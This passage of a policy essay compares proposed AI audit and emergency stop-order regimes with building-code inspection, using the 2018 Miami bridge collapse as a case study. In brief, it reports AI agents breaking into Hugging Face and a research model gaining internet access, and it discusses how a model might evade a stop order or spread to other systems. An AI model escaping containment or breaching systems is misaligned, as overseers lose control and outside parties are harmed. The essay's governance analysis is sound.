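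The EU code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A building code with this second exemption would let a contractor pour concrete without an inspection if no inspector was available. The exemption is evidently there because qualified evaluators might be hard to find.

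### Licensing before there is a method

Much of the argument over California's bills was about whether to create an auditing profession before its methods exist. A coalition of business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, opposed AB 1405 in a letter that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent." They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, clear standards and legal responsibility for misconduct. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, quotes the letter, but the committee's staff suggest that if audit requirements keep failing because nobody has settled who may audit, the state should settle it.

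The committee's staff have a point, since companies will not train auditors for a market that doesn't exist, and legislators are reluctant to require audits that nobody can perform. A register could break this deadlock by giving people a title to work toward. It would also let the state remove auditors who do bad work. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported both bills because there are no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI.

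The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised the more practical concern that the industry is still developing and audits are costly. *AB 1405*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that bill, includes this concern in its record of the group's letter. Cost is a serious objection for a small company that uses AI to screen job applicants, but a minor one for a frontier developer with revenue above $500 million.

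TechNet objected that separate rules in California, Ohio and Connecticut would leave companies facing conflicting sets of "best practices." Construction partly avoids this problem because local building codes, though they differ, mostly refer to the same technical standards. An inspector who moves from Georgia to Washington doesn't have to relearn how to test concrete. AI has no equivalent of ACI 318, the structural concrete code, for states to share.

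The Chamber of Commerce doubted that California could write safety standards for AI. It criticized a draft of SB 813 that would have created a seven-member commission to set two levels of them. The Chamber argued that no seven people could know enough about every use of AI, and that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. The legislature dropped the commission and both levels of standards. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This met much of the Chamber's objection but left nobody with a clear duty to write the standards that auditors lack.

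A license could do harm if the public took it as evidence that the methods work. California's laws reduce this risk a little by requiring the state to declare that registering an auditor isn't an endorsement, and that publishing criteria doesn't endorse any AI system. A company's advertisements may still imply an endorsement.

A state could license auditors sooner, without overstating what they can do, by using categories like New York's. It could certify people separately for checking records and model files, testing cyber abilities, and testing safeguards, and add categories as methods mature. Certification for judging whether a whole safety case is adequate might not exist for years. California's register will list the laws each auditor works under, which is less useful than such categories for finding out whether an auditor can test a model for deception.

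### How many auditors it would take

The Illinois audits may not need many people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each has one audit a year, and each audit occupies eight specialists for three months, the audits would take 120 person-months a year, or ten people working full time.

Checking every model before release would take more people. If each of the five companies released about 30 models a year, as Google would at its autumn pace, and four specialists spent three weeks on each model, the work would occupy about 40 people. These inputs are guesses, and the total could be wrong by a factor of three or more in either direction. But even 120 people would be a small profession compared with building inspection.

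Finding inspectors with the right expertise is probably harder than finding enough inspectors. A team that reviewed a whole safety case might need experts in cyberattacks, biological weapons and deceptive models, and the developers want to hire the same experts. The Carnegie report gives a small example from AI policy. By the time it came out, three of its 18 authors and advisers had moved, one each to Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

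Independence rules shrink the pool further. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign someone to audit a company if that person held an important job there in the past year related to the matter under audit. People doing an audit can't negotiate for a job with the company until they finish. An earlier draft would have made them wait 12 months before taking one, but the final version lets them join the developer the day after the audit ends. That makes recruiting auditors easier, but it also gives people less reason to trust them.

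A state might not need a private profession to check so few developers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch, and that government assessors could be faster and more independent. A public team of a few dozen people could also share what it learned from one developer's mistakes when it examined the next, without passing secrets between competitors. But it would have to recruit from the same small pool, probably on government salaries.

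## Who can stop the work

An Illinois auditor may find that a developer has broken its own safety framework, but the finding doesn't take the model off sale. Premise 5 is that a bad finding can stop the work. Discussions of it often run together four different powers:

- to report a problem;
- to withhold a sign-off that the project needs;
- to order the work to stop;
- to ask a court to stop it.

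Under the model code, a special inspector can report a defect and can refuse to declare in the final report that the work matches the approved plans. That refusal may not affect the contractor for a long time, because a contractor who ignores a defect in the foundations could build for another year before needing the certificate of occupancy. Withholding a sign-off has a faster effect at a hold point, where the crew has to wait for it.

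The special inspector normally can't order the crew to stop work. The building official, or an officer with a similar job, has that power. A local code published by eCode360, for example, gives it to a code enforcement officer, whose order must state the reasons and any conditions for resuming work.

A contract can give an inspector more authority. On some Florida highway projects, a private inspection firm has the same authority as the state's resident engineer. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), mentions one such firm that told a contractor to prop up a cracked bridge pier in Orlando.

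Many employers also let any worker halt a task that looks immediately dangerous. NRCA's *New York City department releases guidance document regarding stop-work orders* (2022), a roofing trade association's news item, calls this "stop-work authority" and notes that it isn't mandatory. An inspector might persuade a crew to pause this way, but a foreman who refused wouldn't be violating a legal order.

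### Stop-work orders in New York City

In New York City, the buildings commissioner or a representative can issue a stop-work order when work violates the code or is dangerous. *Enforcement*, a chapter of the city's administrative code, allows the official to give the order aloud to the owner or the people doing the work, but a written order stating the reason must follow promptly. Work must stop immediately, and the police will help if the commissioner asks.

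A full stop-work order halts everything except the work needed to make the site safe, while a partial order covers one area or one type of work. The NYC Department of Buildings' guide for choosing between them, *Stop Work Order (SWO) Issuance*, lists missing or inadequate special inspections as grounds for a full order, but work that departs from the approved drawings as grounds for only a partial one. The difference makes sense because a known departure often affects one part of a building, whereas after missed inspections nobody knows which parts are sound.

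To get a stop work order lifted, the owner has to correct the problem, ask the unit that issued the order to inspect again, and pay any penalties. Ignoring the order costs $6,000 the first time and $12,000 each time after that. According to the NYC Department of Buildings' *Stop Work Order*, inspectors make surprise visits to check that work hasn't resumed. The commissioner must lift an order that the department issued by mistake.

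At the commissioner's request, the city's lawyers can also ask a judge for a restraining order, with or without notifying the other side first.

When New York City proposes to revoke a building permit, it can stop the work at once and hear objections later. City legislation published by intro.nyc gives the permit holder 10 business days to respond to a notice delivered by hand. A contractor who has done nothing wrong still loses some days of work, but the city evidently considers that better than letting dangerous work continue while it hears the objections.

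### The Florida International University bridge

On March 15, 2018, a 174-foot concrete span of an unfinished pedestrian bridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. Highway rules governed the project instead of the IBC, so it had neither a special inspector nor a building official. But it did have an independent inspection firm, Bolton, Perez, which worked for the university. The contractor was MCM, the designer was FIGG Bridge Engineers, and the Florida Department of Transportation controlled the road.

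All three firms knew about the cracks. Bolton, Perez sent MCM three reports on cracking between February 13 and March 13. On February 24, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack and briefly stopped to look. A crew moved the span into place over the road on March 10. Two days later, MCM sent FIGG 16 photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were rather large and of concern. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that investigators later told the safety board the cracks were 40 times larger than engineers commonly accept.

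FIGG replied on March 13, "We do not see this as a safety issue," and said so again that evening. On the morning of March 15, FIGG's responsible engineer went to see the cracks, then assured the other four parties at a meeting that the cracks raised no safety concern. The minutes kept by Bolton, Perez also record him saying that the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's own minutes omit this. The span fell at 1:46 that afternoon, while a crew was tightening steel rods inside it to reduce the cracking.

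Each of the five parties had some power to stop the work or keep traffic away:

- The Department of Transportation had full authority over the road. It had no inspector on site, and the rules didn't require one.
- FIGG's engineer had the authority, under Florida's rules for engineers, to direct a road closure to protect the public.
- The university could suspend the work under its contract with MCM.
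- Bolton, Perez had the same authority on paper as the department's own engineers, but was supposed to act together with the department and the university.
- MCM already had permission to close two westbound lanes whenever it needed to. Two were closed when the span fell, but the other six lanes of the road were open.

FIGG's assurances probably explain much of the five parties' failure to close the road, though the NTSB report doesn't attribute it to a single cause. To close it, one of the other parties would have had to overrule the engineer who knew the bridge best and was judging his own design. Sharing the authority may also have made it easier for each party to leave the decision to another. The agreement between the department and the university didn't mention closures for structural cracks.

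The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez, also first heard about the plan to tighten the rods at the 9 a.m. meeting, when the crew was already setting up. It asked for a written plan and an independent review before the work began, but got only a verbal explanation. Its specialist in this kind of work wasn't on site, so it sent two other employees to watch, and the one watching the cracks didn't see them grow. A hold point would have made the crew wait for the specialist.

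FIGG's engineer didn't consider the tightening a design change, because it returned the rods to the tension they had before the move, so nobody reviewed it independently. On a building site under the IBC, the equivalent question would be whether the contractor was departing from the approved construction documents, and others besides the engineer would be entitled to answer it.

The original mistake was in FIGG's calculations, which underestimated the load on the connection between a diagonal member and the deck and overestimated the connection's strength. Another firm, Louis Berger, did the independent design review and missed both errors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the review was incomplete and the firm unqualified to do it. In its summary of the case, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida*, the NTSB lists the poor review among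 the causes of the collapse and blames all five parties for not stopping work and closing the road.

Thirty-seven reviewers from the university, the department and other public bodies had access to the plans. The department called its own check "a high-level review only" and didn't examine FIGG's calculations, relying on Louis Berger for that. The reinforcement that investigators sampled after the collapse showed no significant departures from the plans, so a check of the work against the plans would have found little wrong, as at the Hyatt Regency.

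The safety board later recommended that Florida require the road below a bridge to be closed immediately when someone finds structural cracks, according to Construction Junkie's *NTSB Releases Probable Cause of Their 2018 Florida Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Investigation* (2019). Such a rule will sometimes close a road for a harmless crack, but it protects the drivers underneath without anyone having to persuade the designer first.

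### Who could stop an AI release

Two related federal proposals would let someone outside the company stop a release. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would also override some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

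Under the draft Great American AI Act, federally licensed verifiers would audit large frontier developers twice a year. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a verifier could refer any violation to the US attorney general and state attorneys general, and would have to do so if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The attorneys general could then ask a court for an injunction, according to Fathom, so the draft would rely on the courts to stop a dangerous model.

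On July 23, the same two representatives and four others introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that it turns one part of the earlier draft into a bill. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

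The FRONTIER Act appears to have made little progress, and as of early December it seems not to have become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the day it was introduced. In August, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one sponsor was pressing for a September committee session and new language on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17.

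Its emergency orders would work much like stop-work orders, with more safeguards for the developer:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary judgment that the risk is imminent. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
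3. A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, DC. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise.

Every order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

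The bill has nothing like a building permit or a certificate of occupancy. A developer would publish a report before or at release, without waiting for the verifier. Verifiers would report at least every six months, and within a week of learning that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. A developer could therefore release a dangerous model before the verifier had examined it.

The emergency power also covers only imminent catastrophic risks. If a model's safeguards were inadequate but no catastrophe was imminent, the verifier would recommend corrections and give an opinion on the developer's response. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That standard is much harder to apply than a rule about the spacing of steel bars.

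### What the companies and the European Union say

Anthropic's June proposal goes further than the discussion draft. According to Fathom, it would let the government block or deter the release of a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk, while OpenAI's proposal from the same month would let the government only advise.

On September 15, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside audits (CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Supporting audits doesn't commit OpenAI to supporting emergency orders.

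In the European Union, the European Commission already has some power to stop a model. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

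The EU also separates the warning from the decision. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides what to do. As in the FRONTIER Act, the developer doesn't need approval before releasing a model.

| Arrangement | Who would find the danger | Who could stop the model |
|---|---|---|
| US discussion draft, June 2026 | A licensed verifier | A court, if an attorney general asks |
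| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | A licensed verifier or the government | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's proposal | An outside assessor | The government |
| OpenAI's proposal | An auditor hired by the developer | The developer, with government advice |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, sometimes after an alert from scientists | The European Commission |

Developers sometimes stop their own work. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pause was probably expensive, and it shows that a company can halt frontier work for a safety reason. But OpenAI itself decided when to pause, what the pause covered and when it was safe to resume. Similarly, a contractor who sends the crew home after an accident may be acting responsibly, but the city would still want the power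 to keep the site closed.

### Whether the verifier should have a veto

Some people would go beyond the building code and let the verifier block a release directly. This would be faster than the process in the FRONTIER Act, which gives a verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent danger and sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond. With a veto, the model would stay unreleased in the meantime.

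A veto might also deter carelessness. Without facing one, Anthropic corrected several faults that METR found but left others, including flawed answer options in its survey of employees. A developer that couldn't launch until the verifier was satisfied would have a stronger reason to run a better survey.

But verifiers make mistakes, and if dangerous models are rare, most vetoes could be wrong. Suppose a verifier reviews 100 models, of which two are too dangerous to release. It vetoes 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones. On average, it will veto 1.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones, so nearly three-quarters of its vetoes will be errors.

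Now suppose that the verifier can only report, and a public official reviews each objection. The official upholds 95 percent of the correct objections and 20 percent of the mistaken ones. The results are:

| | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier has a veto | 1.80 | 4.90 |
| Official decides | 1.71 | 0.98 |

The official's review spares about 3.9 safe models from a mistaken veto and lets through an additional 0.09 dangerous ones, or about 44 safe models spared for each additional dangerous release. If each mistaken veto cost $100 million, the review would be worth having only if a dangerous release did less than about $4.4 billion of harm. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act both count more than $1 billion of damage as catastrophic, so a catastrophe could do either more or less harm than that. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a high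 rate of false alarms isn't enough to settle the question.

A veto would also give companies more reason to try to influence verifiers. A developer that needs a verifier's approval has a strong reason to choose a lenient one or put pressure on a strict one, and a rival might benefit from a long delay. Reviews would take time even if everyone was honest, which could be a problem when releases are frequent. Google, for example, released four models in seven weeks.

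Due process is perhaps the strongest objection to giving verifiers a veto. A private organization could take a product worth billions off the market without a hearing or an appeal, whereas a public official has to give reasons that a court can examine. Lawmakers could require the same of a verifier, but the verifier would then have much of a regulator's power without being answerable to voters.

Building codes avoid most of these problems by having the special inspector report defects and the building official decide whether to stop the work. An inspector who finds a missing reinforcing bar doesn't have to judge whether it justifies closing the site. The official can consider the inspector's mistakes, the contractor's explanation and the cost of delay. In Miami, however, nobody acted on the reports, even though they reached people with the power to do so.

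One compromise would be a short automatic hold, similar to a hold point in construction. If a verifier found a serious danger, the developer would have to delay the release for, say, ten days while a public official decided whether to extend the hold or lift it. A mistaken finding would delay the release by days instead of months, and the official would have a deadline to act. The FRONTIER Act has no such hold, and its verifiers might not see a model before its release anyway.

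The bill also tries to correct verifiers' incentives by revoking a verifier's license if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would encourage verifiers to report more, but they would also be under pressure to report less because developers would still choose their own verifiers. It is hard to guess which effect would be stronger. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes, which would protect honest ones who make mistakes but also remove a reason to be careful.

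A Secretary of Commerce might also ignore a sound warning, perhaps to protect a favored company. The bill requires the Secretary to send Congress every emergency order, but doesn't clearly require a report on referrals that didn't lead to an order. It also makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protects developers from arbitrary action by other agencies, but if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict the model for that reason.

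The bill would also limit states' power to intervene. It would let state attorneys general receive verifiers' reports and referrals, but it would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, transparency about catastrophic risks and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this clause.

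A coalition of 20 organizations opposes that trade. In a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), it asks for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government, but wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Fifty sets of rules would burden developers, but the Florida case gives some support for a second authority, provided each authority knows it is expected to act alone.

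### Models already in use

Stopping work on the Miami bridge would not have protected drivers unless someone also closed the road, because the cracked span would still have hung over it. New York's code similarly lets the city go beyond a stop-work order by issuing a vacate order, which empties a dangerous building, or a cease-use order, which shuts down dangerous service equipment.

An AI model can also be dangerous at several stages, and stopping it means something different at each:

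| Where the model is | What stopping it would involve | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Halting the computing job and securing the saved copies | The model may already have reached other systems |
| In use inside the company | Removing employees' access and shutting down the model's agents | Outsiders may not know that it is still running |
| Available as an online service | Turning off customers' access, or only the dangerous features | Customers may depend on it |
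| Published for anyone to download | Asking people to delete their copies | Most people can ignore the request |

A company might withhold a dangerous model from customers but still use it to write code and train its successor. This internal use is easy to overlook because nothing is released. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers it. The EU's AI Act is less clear, since it mainly covers models placed on the market, and its preamble excludes some models used only for a company's internal processes.

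It would also be harder to check that an AI company has obeyed a stop order than to check that a builder has. A city inspector can visit a stopped site and see whether anyone is working. An AI company could keep running a copy of the model under another name, and to rule that out, inspectors would need the same full account of its computing that they would need to rule out a secret model.

A complete shutdown could sometimes make the problem worse. Engineers may need to run the model to find out what went wrong, just as a crew on a stopped site may need to prop up a wall. Hospitals or utilities might also rely on the online service. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model only for certain people, purposes or means of access, much like a partial stop-work order.

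The bill extends each order by default to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. A developer therefore couldn't escape an order by making a small change, such as compressing the model or training it a little more, and calling the result a new model.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It could require the developer to take down the official download and stop releasing updates. It would not reach an unrelated person in another country who already had a copy, and thieves who stole an unpublished model would be equally hard to reach.

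The only reliable time to stop a model with public weights is before publication. A building official can empty a finished building found to be unsafe, even years later. A verifier who discovered a serious danger in a model a week after publication could warn people and help them defend themselves, but nobody could recall the model.
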